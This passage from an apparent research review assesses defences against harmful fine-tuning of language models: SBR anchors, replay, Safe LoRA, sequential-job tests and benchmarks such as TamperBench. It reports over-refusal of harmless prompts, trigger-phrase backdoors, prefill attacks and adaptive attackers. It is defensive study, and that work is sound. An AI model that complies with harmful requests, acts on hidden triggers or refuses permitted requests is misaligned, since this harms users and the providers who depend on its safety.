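| Lisa | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| Token-weighted objective | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| SBR | 5.7 | 78.2 |

SBR matched the task score of ordinary fine-tuning, so learning less can't explain its low harmful score. This makes the result stronger evidence than most comparisons in the field. With 30% harmful data, SBR's harmful score on the sentiment task was 7.3 on Llama, 6.2 on Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3 on Gemma-1.1-7B. It added about 7% overhead to training. When the harmful examples showed compliance only if a trigger phrase was present, the harmful score on prompts with the trigger was 4.7 for SBR and 65.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

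A single anchor prompt reduced the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues found that harmful prompts produce final hidden states close to the anchor's, while sentiment sentences produce states much further away. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder comparison. If their hidden states are also close to the anchor's, SBR might make the model refuse them, but the paper doesn't measure over-refusal.

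The anchor also holds the model's state fixed only at the end of the prompt. That state determines the first token of the answer, but later tokens get no direct protection. The tests don't cover attacks in which the user supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, and Qi and colleagues found that many aligned models are vulnerable to these.

The choice of baselines also makes SBR look better. Lisa, Vaccine and Booster used their published settings rather than settings tuned for these models. The comparison omits the methods most similar to SBR, such as Dark Experience Replay and SafeGrad, which also preserve the aligned model's outputs on stored safety prompts. The 50-epoch test covers only one model and one easy task.

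#### When the provider stops enforcing the defence

SBR works only while its penalty is part of the training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested defences that must keep working when the provider doesn't control the training. They built six such defences, including Vaccine and Booster, into four open models, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at three learning rates. All 72 resulting models were more harmful than at release. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended up about as harmful as the undefended one.

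One defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some models became harmful only as they lost general ability. But these results come from fine-tuning on purely harmful data with no provider controlling the training, so they are weak evidence about a constraint that a provider applies at every step. They are a good reason to distrust a short test of any defence for a model whose weights will leave the provider's service.

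### Several jobs in a row

Customers can fine-tune the same model more than once, so a provider also needs to know whether damage to safety builds up. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: Python code, summaries of German news, and science questions. They tried all six orders and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench.

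Every sequence left the model less safe than before. Mistral complied with 52.1% of the harmful requests before the first job and, on average, with 68.7% after the last. Llama's rate started at only 5.8% but reached an average of 33.5%. The order of the jobs mattered a lot. Llama's rate after the science-question job was 10.4% when that job came first, but averaged 47.7% when it came last. A provider that tested the science job only on a fresh model would have badly underestimated the damage. Three consecutive jobs on code alone also raised the rate, by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, so varied tasks weren't necessary.

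#### What replay preserves

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then added 500 stored examples to each job. Of these, 350 were harmful prompts paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. The model could learn from them by training on the supplied answers, by matching the original model's raw output scores (as in Dark Experience Replay), or both.

The table gives averages over three of the orders. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the percentage of difficult but harmless prompts that the model refused.

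| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before any job | 52.1 / 13.0 | 5.8 / 72.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6 / 3.9 | 38.3 / 11.1 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 / 66.4 | 1.2 / 77.2 |
| Original scores | 46.7 / 18.1 | 4.9 / 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 / 60.5 | 1.4 / 72.3 |

Matching the original scores kept each model close to its starting behaviour. That suits Llama if the provider wants to preserve its caution, but Mistral started out complying with about half of the harmful requests. Training on supplied answers made Mistral much safer, but it then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless prompts.

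The customer's own metric would not reveal the over-refusal, because Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. A more balanced set of stored examples helped somewhat. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, over-refusal was 11 points lower in one Mistral sequence using both signals, but harmful compliance was 5.5 points higher.

Safe LoRA gave mixed results in the same study. At a threshold of 0.5, it lowered Llama's attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. The original Llama refused 72.4% of the over-refusal prompts, so both changes moved the model back toward its original behaviour, as simply shrinking the fine-tuning updates would. Mistral didn't improve at that threshold. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado corrected the updates only after all three jobs had finished, whereas a provider would correct each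 one before the next began. They also didn't measure task accuracy with Safe LoRA.

They also checked whether a provider could monitor an internal signal instead of the model's answers. The signal was the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and they measured how far training turned it. On Mistral, matching the original scores hardly turned the direction (cosine 0.98), yet 46.7% of attacks succeeded. Training on supplied answers turned it further (cosine 0.72), but only 1.0% of attacks succeeded. Checking that the direction is preserved therefore can't replace testing the model's behaviour.

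Three jobs is a short sequence, and all the data was harmless. It is not yet known how well these defences work against a customer who spreads harmful examples over many jobs.

### What the tests leave out

Most of the experiments use models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. Some use larger ones, such as the 32-billion-parameter model in the emergent misalignment tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the successor to *SafeTuneBed*, extends its attacks to models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, but it studies open weights, not defences that a provider applies during a customer's fine-tuning job. By comparison, Inkling, which customers can fine-tune on Tinker, has 975 billion parameters.

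The harmful data is also narrow. In both *Antidote* and *Safety Anchor*, the customer's harmful examples, the defender's safety data and the test prompts all come from BeaverTails. The researchers kept the examples separate, but the defender still sees the same kinds of request that the customer will use. A real customer's data could look quite different.

Nearly all the tests score a model's answer to a single question. An agent, which takes actions through tools, can do harm over many steps without writing anything that a judge would flag. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that training aligned models on ordinary agent tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful ones. Its defence adds an automatically generated opening to the agent's responses to steer it toward refusing harmful requests. This improved safety in web navigation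 and code generation, but because the defence acts on the responses, the result doesn't show whether a constraint on the weights would protect an agent. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) is closer to the methods in this report because it builds a defence for code generation into the fine-tuning objective.

Direct tests of defences under reinforcement fine-tuning are hard to find. Kaczér and colleagues checked whether a model could still learn mathematics through reinforcement fine-tuning with their defences in place, but not whether the defences kept the model safe when a grader rewarded harmful answers. Results from supervised training may not apply to reinforcement fine-tuning, where the model generates its own training answers and the provider has no file of harmful examples to inspect.

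There is also little evidence about attackers who know the defence. The closest test is *TamperBench*, in which Hossain and colleagues searched through 40 training configurations for each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's general ability. Each of the 21 models, including five with built-in defences, was vulnerable to at least one attack. The most harmful result for each model exceeded 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

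That search assumes an attacker who holds the weights and controls every part of the fine-tuning. An attacker using a hosted service has fewer options, so the defences could hold up much better there. An equivalent test for a hosted service would give the attacker a full description of the defence and let them choose the training file and every setting the service offers, for as many jobs as a customer could afford.
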